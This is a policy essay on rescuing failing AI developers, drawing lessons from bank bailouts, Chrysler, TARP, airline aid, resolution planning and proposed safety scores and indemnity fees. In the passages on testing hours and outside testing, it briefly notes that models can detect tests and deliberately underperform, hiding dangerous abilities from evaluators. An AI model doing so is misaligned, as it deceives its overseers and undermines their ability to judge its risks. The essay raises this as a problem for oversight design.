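A government that cannot let a whole industry fail can still choose which firms to help. *Let the Worst One Fail* (Philippon and Wang, 2021) proposes a plan for banks based on this idea. The total shortage of capital in a crisis may determine how much the government has to spend, but not how it divides the money. Under the plan, banks that did better than the median would get more, and the others would get less or go through resolution.

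Suppose the government will spend 40 on two banks in a crisis. If it gives each bank 20 regardless of how they behaved, neither gains from being careful. If it gives 35 to the better performer and 5 to the other, coming first is worth an extra 30. Extra care that raises a bank's chance of coming first from 50% to 70% is then worth 6, so if it costs 4, both banks take it. Each then has a 50% chance again and expects to receive 20, and the government still spends 40. The plan doesn't rely on a promise to refuse help that would be hard to keep, because the government spends what it would have wanted to spend anyway.

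Philippon and Wang also argue that a government with more money can discourage recklessness, whereas economists usually worry that it will encourage it. A bank's owners cannot lose more than their whole stake, which limits how far the government can punish the loser. With a larger budget, the government can widen the gap between winner and loser by paying the winner more.

The plan depends on whether the surviving firms can replace the failed one. A government will want to save a bank that does something no other bank can, however badly it has performed. The plan therefore works better for chatbots, whose users can switch easily, than for models built into a ministry's systems.

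Links between firms cause a more serious problem. In the model, if money given to one bank flows on to others, the cheapest way to steady the system is to give everything to the most connected bank. That bank is then fully insured and takes as much risk as it can. OpenAI is in a similar position because many cloud companies, chip suppliers and data-centre lenders depend on its payments, and money given to a safer rival would not reach them. Philippon and Wang propose earmarking the funds so that a rescued bank cannot use them mainly to repay other banks. For AI, the equivalent would be to help a sound supplier directly if it needed it, and to rank OpenAI like any other developer.

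The hardest problem is choosing what to rank developers by. Philippon and Wang rank banks by their returns during the crisis, because returns in normal times are a poor guide. Differences between banks' share returns did not begin to predict which banks would suffer in the 2008 crisis until after the end of 2006. Ranking AI developers by revenue would harm safety, because it would add public money to the prize for winning the race. A count of past accidents would also mislead, since a developer could be careless for years before anything went badly wrong.

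A ranking would therefore need direct measures of safety, and these are at an early stage. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes three scores for models that developers use internally. The first multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and reach to estimate how much damage it could do. The second adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and deeper access. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta wants the scores to determine how strict a developer's safeguards must be, rather than which developers get rescued.

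A ranking of developers could change with the weights used to score testing hours. Mehta gives an hour of testing with full access to a model a weight of 1, and an hour with only an ordinary customer's access a weight of 0.2. If equally independent testers spent 1,000 hours on one developer's model with customer access and 300 hours on another's with full access, the scores would be 200 and 300. If the lower weight were 0.4, the first developer would score 400 and rank higher. Mehta calls these weights illustrative placeholders and warns that a heavily tested model is not always safer. Models can also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, which could hide dangerous abilities from the people doing the ranking.

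Developers would have strong reasons to manipulate the scores if billions of dollars depended on them. Philippon and Wang accept that banks might do the same, or try to harm one another's performance, and suggest weakening the incentives if that happens. AI developers can now publish safety techniques that help everyone, but a ranking would also discourage them from sharing, because the techniques would help their rivals overtake them.

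On present evidence, officials could not rank two reasonably careful developers well enough to decide which should survive. They might be able to identify a developer that had hidden an incident or refused access to testers. Excluding only such developers from rescue would lose most of the precision of Philippon and Wang's plan, but it would still give developers some reason to be careful.

Mehta also proposes a special category for developers whose failure would harm the wider AI sector. These developers would face stricter requirements, as large banks do. But the category could lead lenders to expect a rescue, as a badly written list of essential services could.

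### Helping a rival, and the race with China

A developer that is losing could join a rival instead of gambling or asking for a rescue. OpenAI's 2018 charter included a similar commitment about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The charter described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

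In the race model, keeping such a promise would make the outcome safer, because it would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge for this reason. But the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified and gave outsiders no way to enforce the promise. The promise was also meant for a situation where a rival was close to success, not one where OpenAI could not pay its bills. If OpenAI were in that position, its directors would have to consider its creditors and could hardly give away its staff and models. Selling OpenAI to the rival might achieve much the same result, if competition authorities allowed it.

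Rivalry with China is the main strategic argument for keeping every American developer in business. The race model can account for this rivalry by letting enmity differ between teams. Suppose the leading American developer has a capability of 1.0, the second American developer 0.9, and the best Chinese developer 0.6, and everyone knows these figures. Enmity towards the leader is 0.5 for the second American developer and 1 for the Chinese developer. To stay ahead of the second American developer, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2 (its lead of 0.1 divided by 0.5). To stay ahead of the Chinese developer alone, it would only have to lower its safety to 0.4 (its lead of 0.4 divided by 1).

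If the second American developer closed, the leader could therefore double its safety level, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. Rescuing the second developer would give up that gain, but so would letting it fail if its staff or model weights then helped the Chinese developer reach 0.8. In that case, securing the weights could matter more than rescuing the company.

The case for rescue is stronger if the developer in trouble is the only one ahead of China, since its failure would give China the lead. But more than one developer was ahead in the July 2026 hacking test, in which the best closed models easily outperformed the Chinese model Kimi K3. Google could also have continued if OpenAI or Anthropic had failed. A government that cares who wins, as well as whether the winner's AI is safe, may still want a second American developer in reserve. But the race model predicts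 that, with or without rescues, developers will take fewer precautions if officials persuade them that losing to China would be as bad as a disaster.

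## Conditions attached to rescues, and what they achieved

A government that doubts it could refuse a rescue can still set the conditions a firm must accept in return for public support. Strict conditions can limit what taxpayers lose and make a rescue less attractive to firms that might want one later. Past rescuers mostly used conditions to protect money and jobs. Anyone rescuing an AI developer would also need to protect safety, which is harder to measure.

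### How each kind of condition works

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), studied the American rescues of the 1970s with help from more than 100 participants. GAO's *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984) advises the government to charge the firm for the risk, take collateral, approve the firm's major plans, and ask everyone who would lose from its failure to make sacrifices.

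Charging more for a guarantee when the risk is higher discourages gambling, but a firm near failure may be unable to pay. Suppose a $1 billion guarantee has a 20% chance each year of costing the government $500 million. A fair fee would be $100 million a year, which could itself push the firm into default. GAO therefore recommends charging less than the full price in fees and collecting more in another form, such as shares.

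Security gives the government a claim on particular assets ahead of other lenders. Those lenders then bear more of any loss, so they have more reason to watch the firm. But a firm may own little that anyone else wants, and GAO warns that specialised equipment can be worth very little once the firm stops operating. An AI developer would be a difficult case because it rents many of its chips and its weights lose value within months.

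The government can also make existing creditors contribute, though they won't give up more than they would lose in bankruptcy. If they expect to recover 60 cents on the dollar in court, they might agree to give up 35 cents but not 50. Bondholders are numerous and hard to trace, and in some of the rescues GAO studied they gained considerably without giving up anything.

If shareholders lose their stake, they gain nothing from a rescue. They can reduce this loss by taking dividends while the firm is still healthy, or by lobbying for loans, which leave their shares intact. Dismissing managers penalizes the people who chose the risks, but managers who expect dismissal may delay asking for help until the losses are much larger.

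Limits on pay and dividends keep public money inside the firm and give managers a reason to repay it. A firm can avoid these limits by raising kinds of pay they don't cover, or by repaying early. Rules on conduct, such as a ban on layoffs, can protect workers or customers directly, but firms may defeat their purpose while still following the wording.

Governments often take a share of later gains through warrants, which let them buy the firm's shares at a fixed price. If that price is $13 and the shares rise to $30, each warrant is worth at least $17. If the shares never rise above $13, the warrants may bring in nothing, but the firm has not had to spend cash on them either.

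Such a share can discourage gambling if it is large enough. In the earlier example of a firm with guaranteed debt and no franchise value, the owners earn 20 from the safe project and have an even chance of earning 70 or nothing from the risky one. If the government took more than 60% of any profit above 20, a successful gamble would leave the owners less than 40, or less than 20 on average, so they would choose the safe project. Real warrants rarely take so much. *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the costs of laws for Congress, gives a more modest reason to expect warrants to limit moral hazard. They dilute existing shareholders, so firms have less reason to count on help on favourable terms.

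### Chrysler's loan guarantees, 1979–1983

Chrysler lost $1.1 billion in 1979, after misjudging demand for small cars and spending heavily to meet new federal standards. The *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* (1980) allowed up to $1.5 billion in guarantees, but only if at least $1.43 billion came from other sources. That sum included $650 million from American and foreign lenders, $300 million from selling assets, $250 million from state and other governments, and $180 million from suppliers and dealers. Separately, unionised workers had to give up $462.5 million in wages and benefits over three years, and other staff had to give up $125 million.

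Chrysler could pay no dividends while the guarantees lasted. A board led by the Treasury secretary could inspect all of Chrysler's records and had to review every contract worth $10 million or more. If the board could not certify that a contract was compatible with repayment, all the guaranteed loans became due immediately. Chrysler's officials told GAO that the threshold was far too low for a company that routinely signed much larger contracts.

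Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion under a government guarantee and repaid it in 1983, seven years early. It also gave the government warrants on 14.4 million shares, and bought the warrants back that September for $311 million. The government therefore made a profit, but Chrysler still received a subsidy. The guarantee cut its borrowing rate from about 20% to about 12%, in return for a 1% fee. According to a later official estimate that allowed for market risk, the guarantee was worth $348 million when the government issued it, while the expected fees and warrants were worth $109 million.

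It is hard to say how much the conditions contributed to the recovery. *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* (Bickley, 2008) reports critics' view that Chrysler recovered only because the American government got Japan to limit its car exports from 1981. Those limits helped Ford and General Motors too. By 1984 Chrysler employed about half as many people as before the rescue, and GAO asked whether the goal of maintaining employment had been met.

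Supporters of the guarantees cited a simulation in which Chrysler's collapse eliminated 500,000 jobs in the near term. Opponents replied that Ford and General Motors would pick up some of its sales, and that profitable parts of the company, such as its tank business, would survive a bankruptcy. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chrysler Bail-Out Bust* (1983) argues that Chrysler in effect went bankrupt anyway, since its creditors took large losses. If so, the rescue probably made the reorganisation faster and less disruptive rather than saving the whole company.

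GAO also found a gap in the Act that matters for AI. Members of Congress had praised Chrysler's new fuel-efficient cars as important to the nation, but the Act set no minimum for research spending or the number of engineers. Chrysler was under orders to cut costs and could have cut the work that Congress most wanted to keep.

### TARP and the banks that repaid early

Under TARP, the Treasury bought preferred shares from hundreds of banks, starting in October 2008. The shares generally paid 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, and the increase gave banks more reason to repay. The Treasury also took warrants from banks with publicly traded shares.

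In February 2009 Congress banned most bonuses for the 25 highest-paid people at each of the banks that had received the most bailout money. The same law let banks repay without raising private capital to replace the public money. In June the Treasury allowed ten large banks to return $68 billion. The bonus ban gave their executives a personal reason to repay, but the banks also wanted to stop paying dividends to the government and to escape the stigma of a bailout.

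Early repayment suited taxpayers, but it ended the conditions first at the banks with the best access to private money. The same could happen with an AI developer. If investors regained confidence and the developer repaid its loan, the loan's safety terms would end just as the developer had money for a larger training run. A government that wanted those terms to last would have to write a contract that kept them in force for a fixed period, even if the developer repaid early.

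| TARP programme | Amount paid out | Final result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Main programme of bank share purchases | $205 billion | $16 billion gain |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | $8 billion gain |
| AIG | $68 billion | $15 billion cost |
| Car industry | $80 billion | $12 billion cost |
| Help for homeowners | $31 billion | $31 billion cost |
| All TARP programmes | $444 billion | $31 billion cost |

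These figures come from CBO (2024). They leave out the expense of running the programmes, which GAO put at $2.1 billion by September 2023.

The gain on bank shares does not show that the Treasury charged enough. Suppose it invests $100 with a 90% chance of getting back $108 and a 10% chance of getting back $20. It will probably make a profit, but on average it gets back only $99.20. CBO notes that TARP's transactions carried substantial risk and that their final cost was near the low end of expectations. The accounts also don't show how many banks would have failed without help. Some would have survived, since not every approved bank took the money. The studies of TARP also showed that the conditions did not stop many approved banks from making riskier loans.

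### General Motors and Chrysler, 2009

The car rescues of 2009 had much stricter terms for owners. Between December 2008 and March 2009, the Treasury set aside about $36 billion for the industry, according to GAO. To keep their loans, General Motors and Chrysler had to show how they could become viable. On 30 March President Obama rejected both plans and gave General Motors 60 days and Chrysler 30 to produce better ones. Rick Wagoner, the chief executive of General Motors, resigned at the administration's request.

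Both companies then went through bankruptcy, and their old shareholders lost everything. Chrysler's secured lenders received about 29 cents on the dollar. Most of Chrysler's business passed to a new company that was 67.7% owned by a trust that paid for retired workers' health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TARP Assistance for Chrysler*. Some lenders complained that the trust, whose claim was unsecured, had done better than they had. The government replied that the lenders would have received less if Chrysler had closed.

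Fiat, the Italian carmaker, took over Chrysler's management and received 20% of the new company without paying cash. It could earn another 15% in three steps, one of which required building a car in the United States that travelled 40 miles on a gallon of fuel. Because Fiat was rewarded for meeting this condition, the government did not have to threaten a fragile company to enforce it. New Chrysler repaid $5.9 billion in May 2011, six years early, and Fiat bought the American government's stake for $560 million that July.

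The government's rejection of the plans in March was believable because it was prepared to finance a bankruptcy that could keep the factories running. Private lenders probably could not have financed one during the credit crisis. General Motors needed about $33 billion for its bankruptcy, roughly four times what private lenders provided for LyondellBasell's. Without public money, General Motors might well have closed, which would also have hurt suppliers that served other carmakers.

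The administration chose not to run the companies day to day or use its shares to pursue wider policies, which made it easier to sell the shares and leave. A government that rescued an AI developer partly to protect safety could not stay as uninvolved.

### Airline payroll support, 2020

In spring 2020 air travel fell by more than 90%. Congress offered airlines and their contractors money to pay wages, and after two extensions the Treasury had paid out $59 billion. CBO reports that the largest recipients gave the government warrants and $15 billion of notes, a form of debt. About three-quarters of the aid never had to be repaid. The Treasury sold the warrants in 2024 for $483 million, less than 1% of the aid, whereas Chrysler's warrants had brought in about 26% of the money it borrowed.

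Under the first round of CARES Act payroll support, companies could not lay off workers against their will or cut their pay rates until 30 September 2020. They could not buy back shares or pay dividends until 30 September 2021, and limits on high salaries lasted until March 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Payroll Support to Air Carriers and Contractors*.

The companies used the gaps in these rules. A contractor had to keep its workers only after it signed an agreement, and the Treasury took months to complete some agreements. In the meantime, at least 15 contractors laid off or furloughed more than 16,600 people, yet the Treasury still based these contractors' support on their earlier payrolls. Airlines could also encourage staff to leave voluntarily. The day after the first layoff ban ended, American Airlines and United began furloughing about 32,000 workers.

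The aid to airlines probably saved many jobs. At the end of 2020, air travel was still down by more than half, while airline employment had fallen by only 17%. But some airlines had alternatives to the aid. The Congressional Budget Office says that several raised a total of more than $50 billion in private markets, and that large airlines could have renegotiated their debts in bankruptcy, though not all of them at the same time. It adds that the aid may have led airlines to expect another rescue and prepare less for the next shock.

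A separate loan programme had strict terms. Congress authorised $46 billion for airlines and businesses important to national security. Borrowers had to show that they could not get credit elsewhere, and the Treasury tried to charge interest that reflected the risk. It lent less than $3 billion, partly because airlines could get more generous payroll support instead. About $700 million went to Yellow, a trucking company that later went bankrupt. The Treasury's 30% stake in Yellow became worthless, but the company repaid the loan after selling its assets.

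The Treasury checked repayment of these loans far better than it checked the borrowers' conduct. For *Weaknesses in Treasury's CARES Act Loan Monitoring* (2023), the Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery sampled 17 of the 35 borrowers and rated the monitoring of interest and principal as high, of executive pay as medium, and of dividends and share buybacks as low. Borrowers mostly certified their own compliance, and for one quarter they answered 26 questions but attached an average of only three documents. The question meant to cover lobbying did not explicitly mention it. Treasury staff did not review answers about the first quarter of 2021 until spring 2022. GAO found that the Treasury was also slow to set up monitoring of the payroll support.

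### Safety conditions for an AI developer

A government could make aid to an AI developer conditional on safety as well as repayment. The audit of the pandemic loans suggests that the government would need inspectors in place before paying out any money, and should not rely on the developer's own certificates.

| Condition | Who could check it | What would count as a breach | Could the state credibly withdraw aid? |
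|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Auditors with access to cloud companies' records | Using more computing than the limit without permission | Yes, if it could stop paying for that run alone |
| Outside testing | A government testing institute | Refusing access, or releasing a model before the tests finish | Yes, if each payment depended on completed tests |
| Secure custody of weights | Security agencies and specialists hired to attempt break-ins | Copying or moving the weights without approval | It could, but this would not recover a stolen copy |
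| Protected safety budget and staff | Accountants, and inspectors who interview staff in confidence | Spending below the minimum, or dismissing protected staff without consent | Probably not, if the developer would fail as a result |
| Limits on releases | Customers and rivals for public releases, inspectors for internal use | Offering or using a model without approval | Less so once important customers depended on the model |

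A cap on training runs is fairly easy to check while a developer rents its chips, because its suppliers keep records for billing. The developer might divide a run among several suppliers or describe its stages as separate experiments, so the cap would have to apply to the total. A fixed cap also becomes looser as training methods improve, because the same amount of computing produces more capable models. If the cap kept the developer from training a competitive model, the developer might lose the customers whose payments it needed to repay the government.

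The contract should define a breach of the outside testing condition as an act, such as withholding a model, rather than as a poor score. Experts can disagree about what a score means, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The contract should also specify full access and enough time for testers, because otherwise the developer could meet the condition by giving them a few hours with the public version.

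Punishment after a breach helps least when the condition concerns custody of the model weights. A government could instead require both the developer and an outside custodian to approve any transfer of a complete copy, and it could pay for better security before lending money for anything else. These measures would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it, because staff would still need to run the model every day.

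A minimum safety budget would fill the gap that GAO found in the Chrysler Act, but a company could relabel other spending to meet it, for example by counting work that makes a chatbot more reliable for customers as safety research. The condition would therefore have to specify the work, the people and the computing power it protected. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported the next year that the team never received it.

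Limits on releases would have to cover previews and experimental versions, such as the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as finished products. Anyone can see when a company opens a model to the public, but inspectors would need access to the company's internal systems to know when it begins using one for its own research.

Withdrawing aid after a developer breaches its conditions raises the same commitment problem as refusing a rescue. If officials expect the developer's failure to cost the public much more than tolerating the breach, they will be tempted to tolerate it. The Chrysler Act's penalty, immediate repayment of every loan, would have been so destructive that the company could reasonably doubt the loan guarantee board would impose it for a minor breach.

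Smaller penalties would be easier to enforce. The contract could give the government another 1% of the company for each confirmed breach. At a company worth $60 billion, that would cost the other owners $600 million without interrupting the service. Managers could lose their bonuses or jobs. The government could also copy the Fiat arrangement and let owners recover part of their stake when outside inspectors confirm a safety improvement. That would give owners a reason to be careful, though it would also make the rescue less harsh.

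These terms would bind only the developer that took the money. Its rivals could keep training and releasing models without them, and a developer might avoid asking for aid until its finances and its safety work were already in a bad state. Safety laws that applied to every developer would avoid both problems and remain in force after a loan ended. Rescue conditions make more sense as an addition to such laws, for example to protect the model weights of a company whose security staff may be about to leave.

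### Compulsory indemnity with a price for risk

A government could also charge developers for its protection before any accident happens. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory public indemnity for disasters too large for private insurers. The government would cover damage for which the developer would otherwise be liable, and in return each developer would pay a fee for every training run above a certain size. The scheme would cover accidents, not unpaid loans, but it addresses the same worry that a company will take risks if it expects the public to bear the loss for free.

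American nuclear operators already pay for a public indemnity, but Trout points out that the fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by running a plant more safely. For AI, Trout wants the fee to reflect experts' estimates of the risk. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, then ask independent experts and the developers how likely each disaster is. The agency would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year.

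To encourage honest answers, the agency would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of experts call a disaster likely, but on average they predicted that only 20% would, those who gave that answer earn a bonus and those who gave the other answer lose money. The method works because people tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is. Someone who sincerely considers a disaster likely will therefore expect that answer to be surprisingly common, and can expect to earn the most by giving it.

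This works only if respondents believe that enough others will be honest. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when the agency calculates that developer's fee, and making sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers. Collusion would also carry heavy fines.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, giving more public money to projects that several developers supported. Under the proposed formula, the agency sets a project's total funding by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million of public money. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the project would receive no public money. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, which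 no single developer has enough reason to fund.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to price the risk. GAO pointed out in 1984 that a one-off loan guarantee has no record of similar loans from which to estimate losses, and there is even less of a record for AI catastrophes. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance per training run implies a fee of $1 billion, while a 1 in 100,000 chance implies $10 million. Experts could sincerely disagree by that much. The survey could reward honest answers, but it could not correct a mistake that most experts shared. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

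Even an inaccurate price might be better than none. Suppose the true cost of the risk is $2 billion for a careless developer and $1 billion for a careful one, but the survey produces fees of $200 million and $100 million. A developer would still save $100 million by being careful, so it would have some reason to be. This would work only if experts knew enough about each developer to tell which was more careful. If they could judge only the amount of computing in a training run, the fee would have the same flaw as the nuclear scheme.

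The scheme would be hardest to apply to a developer that was running out of money. The fee would fall due while the developer was trying to pay for a new model, and if money troubles had led it to cut safety work, an accurate fee would be higher. Officials who feared the company's collapse might waive the fee or defer it. The developer would then have public cover it had not paid for, just when its owners had the most reason to gamble.

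## Planning the orderly failure of a critical firm

Rescue conditions apply to a firm only after it has asked for help. A government can also require a critical firm to plan for its own failure while the firm still has the money and staff to do so. Large banks have had to write such plans since the 2008 crisis, and Britain has made similar preparations for energy suppliers and government contractors.

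### How banks plan for failure

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, sets the standard that most large countries follow for handling failing banks. Under it, a bank's shareholders and unsecured creditors take the losses in the order they would in a liquidation, and taxpayers lose nothing.

Regulators first decide which banks must plan for their own failure. American law originally required plans from every bank with more than $50 billion of assets. Regulators narrowed the rule in 2019, which exempted American Express, but the company grew into a stricter category in August 2024 and had to file again (American Express, 2025). Size is an imperfect test. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list of globally important banks, yet its failure frightened depositors at banks with similar businesses.

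Each covered bank lists the services that others depend on, such as payments, and maps the staff, software, subsidiaries and contracts needed to provide them. For example, a payments business may use software that a sister company owns and can withdraw if the bank becomes insolvent. Once the bank knows this, it can rewrite the contract to keep the software available.

The bank also needs funding that can absorb losses. Suppose it has assets of 100, funded by 88 of deposits and ordinary debts, 7 of special bonds and 5 of shareholders' money. If it loses 8, the shareholders lose their 5 and the bondholders lose 3. The authority turns the remaining 4 of bonds into new shares, and the bank reopens with assets of 92, debts of 88 and capital of 4. Regulators call this a bail-in, because the bank's own investors supply the new capital.

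In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans and can penalize a bank for a bad one. After they rejected Wells Fargo's plan in December 2016, they barred the bank from setting up international units or buying non-bank subsidiaries, as Cetorelli and Traina (2018) recount in *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*.

Resolution starts when the authority judges that a bank is no longer viable and has no reasonable prospect of recovery. The authority can then bail in creditors, sell the bank, or move its essential business to a temporary bridge bank. It withdraws once a buyer or the new shareholders can run the business without support. American living wills assume that the parent company goes through ordinary bankruptcy, so planning can improve Chapter 11 instead of replacing it.

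### Whether planning changed banks' behaviour

Cetorelli and Traina tested whether living wills made investors less confident of a rescue. They studied 159 American banks from 2009 to 2016, of which 23 had to file plans. They compared each of the 23 with a weighted mix of the other banks, choosing the weights so that the mix's funding costs were similar to that bank's before the rule took effect.

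Afterwards, the 23 banks' average cost of capital was 0.22 percentage points higher than the comparison's, an increase of about 10%. The rise was larger at banks whose failure would have done more damage. The cost of deposits, which are insured, barely changed. Cetorelli and Traina conclude that living wills reduced the subsidy banks get from expected rescues by roughly $42 billion a year.

That figure may not reflect the effect of living wills alone. The banks with living wills had an average market value of $40.6 billion, against $8.9 billion for the weighted mix, because every American bank of JPMorgan's size was subject to the rule. The largest banks also faced new stress tests and capital rules in the same years. The banks with living wills cut their debt by about 1.5%, which by itself raises the average cost of capital. Replacing 1.5 points of debt that costs 1% with equity that costs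 10% adds about 0.13 points, more than half of the measured effect, even if expectations of a rescue stay the same. The rise of about 0.8 points in the cost of equity is better evidence, because less debt should normally lower that cost.

The Financial Stability Board (2021) evaluated the whole set of too-big-to-fail reforms, including higher capital and closer supervision. It concluded that they had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, and that signs of moral hazard had "moved in the right direction". But its draft, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), found that large banks could still borrow more cheaply than others, by at least as much as before the 2008 crisis. This advantage had shrunk since 2012 and was smaller in countries that had gone further with resolution reforms.

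Few banks had been through resolution by then, so the FSB had to infer most of this from market prices. *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (Hellwig, 2021) criticises the FSB's draft for taking too narrow a view of equity. A bank with plenty of equity can absorb losses without having to shrink quickly, which also protects other firms. Similarly, cash in hand would help an AI developer's customers more than a promise to convert its bonds into shares.

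### Credit Suisse

The crisis at Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, tested a finished plan in March 2023. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes what happened. Customers had been leaving since October 2022, at times withdrawing 12–15 billion Swiss francs a day. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had begun intensive preparations in the summer of 2022 and valued the bank twice. On Saturday 18 March it sent nearly final documents to regulators abroad.

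Under the plan, shareholders would have lost everything and more than 50 billion francs of bonds and similar debt would have turned into capital. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with new managers and capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, roughly four times what regulators required.

Instead, the authorities arranged a sale to UBS, its larger rival. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, less than half the bank's market value on the Friday. Holders of a riskier class of bond, with a face value of about 16 billion francs, got nothing, although they ranked ahead of shareholders. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in new loans. An emergency decree let the merger go ahead without a vote by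 either bank's shareholders.

Swiss officials thought the sale was more likely to calm markets. They worried about the effects of imposing losses on so many bondholders, and about whether customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse on its own. The second worry was reasonable. The bank was failing because customers were withdrawing their money, even though it still met its capital requirements that Sunday. A capital ratio of 44% would not have addressed that main problem, whereas UBS could offer customers a name they trusted.

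The FSB argues that the episode supports resolution planning because the plan gave officials a workable alternative. The plan probably strengthened their bargaining position, and the preparatory work on valuation was useful for either option. But bondholders learned that even when a resolution plan is ready, a government may prefer a deal that spares most of them. Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* quotes Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, as saying that the sale overturned the expected order of losses. The plan would have imposed losses on more creditors and needed less public support.

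The plan involved less support, but it still relied on a central bank loan of up to 100 billion francs with a government guarantee. Taxpayers lost nothing after the sale, because the bank had repaid its government-guaranteed loans by the end of May and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August.

FINMA had prepared only the bail-in in detail and had not planned to sell the whole bank through resolution, because of its size and complexity. Planners for an AI developer should expect a last-minute offer from a rival. The plan should also set out how a sale would affect owners, creditors and safety commitments. Otherwise, officials will have to settle those questions in one weekend.

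### What regulators have changed since

Switzerland has responded by asking for more capital. trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026) reports that the upper house voted 29 to 16 in September to make UBS cover 90% of its stakes in foreign subsidiaries with its highest-quality capital. A lower-house committee backed the same figure on 24 November, according to *Lex UBS* (2026). The Swiss parent would then have shareholders' money to cover most of the loss if it had to sell a foreign business cheaply in a crisis.

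American regulators are moving towards shorter plans. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed changes to a separate rule that covers insured banks rather than their parent companies. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains that the proposal would raise the asset threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion, exempt 16 of the 48 banks now covered, and remove more than half of the required content. Banks would no longer have to describe how they might fail or propose a strategy for handling it, and the FDIC would stop judging whether plans are credible. It would still require a map of the bank's computer systems, a list of key staff, and the daily times at which it could halt payments. A companion proposal would adjust insurance charges for banks that can quickly assemble the records a buyer would need.

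The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, argues that the FDIC and the bidders will decide how a failed bank is sold, whatever the bank planned beforehand. The American bank failures of 2023 partly support this. The FSB found that officials handling them lacked information for buyers and mature plans for keeping key staff, which are practical matters that a long strategy document does not settle.

Reviews can also become a formality. In May 2026 regulators reported no shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking* (2026). In September they doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible, but issued no formal deficiency against it or 14 other banks (Sanneh, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*, 2026). A new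 AI authority might also hesitate to fail a doubtful plan, since even regulators with years of practice seem to.

An AI developer's models change every few months, so a long hypothetical strategy would go out of date even faster than a bank's. But the FDIC can do without the banks' strategies because it has closed hundreds of banks itself, whereas no agency has closed an AI developer. The European Union's approach, in which the resolution authority writes the plan and the bank supplies the data, may suit AI better because officials have to learn how the firm works before it fails.

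### Bulb and Carillion

Britain normally moves a failed energy supplier's customers to another supplier within days. Between 2021 and 2022 it did this for more than two dozen suppliers, at a cost of about £2.7 billion, or £94 per household. Bulb, with about 1.5 million customers, was too big for any rival to absorb at short notice, so in November 2021 it became the first energy supplier to enter special administration. Administrators ran the company with government loans, and customers kept their supply.

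Energy suppliers usually buy much of their gas and electricity in advance. The government did not let Bulb's administrators do so, which left the public exposed to the sharp rise in wholesale prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. In November 2022 the official budget forecaster estimated the cost at £6.5 billion. Octopus Energy took over Bulb's customers that December, after 13 months of administration, and prices then fell. By March 2023 the government expected to provide about £3 billion and get back all but £246 million, according to the National Audit Office.

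The estimated loss from Bulb fell by more than £6 billion in four months, mostly because energy became cheaper. For an AI developer, the equivalent exposure would be to the price of computing power. An administrator who had to rent chips month by month could face a similar bill if prices jumped, so buying computing power in advance matters as much as the size of the loan. Bulb's case also shows that a temporary arrangement can last more than a year when only a few rivals are large enough to buy the business.

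Carillion, a construction and services company with about 420 British public contracts, collapsed in January 2018 with £29 million in cash and debts of nearly £7 billion. It had too little money for an ordinary administration, so it went straight into liquidation. The government provided £150 million so that staff could keep cleaning hospitals and serving school meals. Those services continued, but building work on two large hospitals stopped, and both opened years late.

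Later that year the Cabinet Office asked Capita, Serco and Sopra Steria, three other large contractors, to draw up living wills, and in 2019 it extended the idea to suppliers of critical services generally. The contractors had to explain their corporate structure and show how the government could take a service back or pass it to someone else. These plans have not been tested by a failure as severe as Carillion's. When Interserve, another big contractor, failed in March 2019, the business was still worth saving, so its lenders took over and services continued.

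Carillion ran hospital kitchens and built hospitals. Similarly, an AI developer answers customers' requests and trains new models. A small fund can keep the developer answering requests for a while, but it cannot finish training the next model.

### Which developers would need a plan

A threshold based on a developer's size would not account for how widely other firms use its models. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when many AI agents run on the same model, one fault can affect all their users at once. A sudden closure would do the same. A developer with modest revenue could matter a great deal if most banks' fraud-detection software depended on its model, while a chatbot with far more users might be easy to replace.

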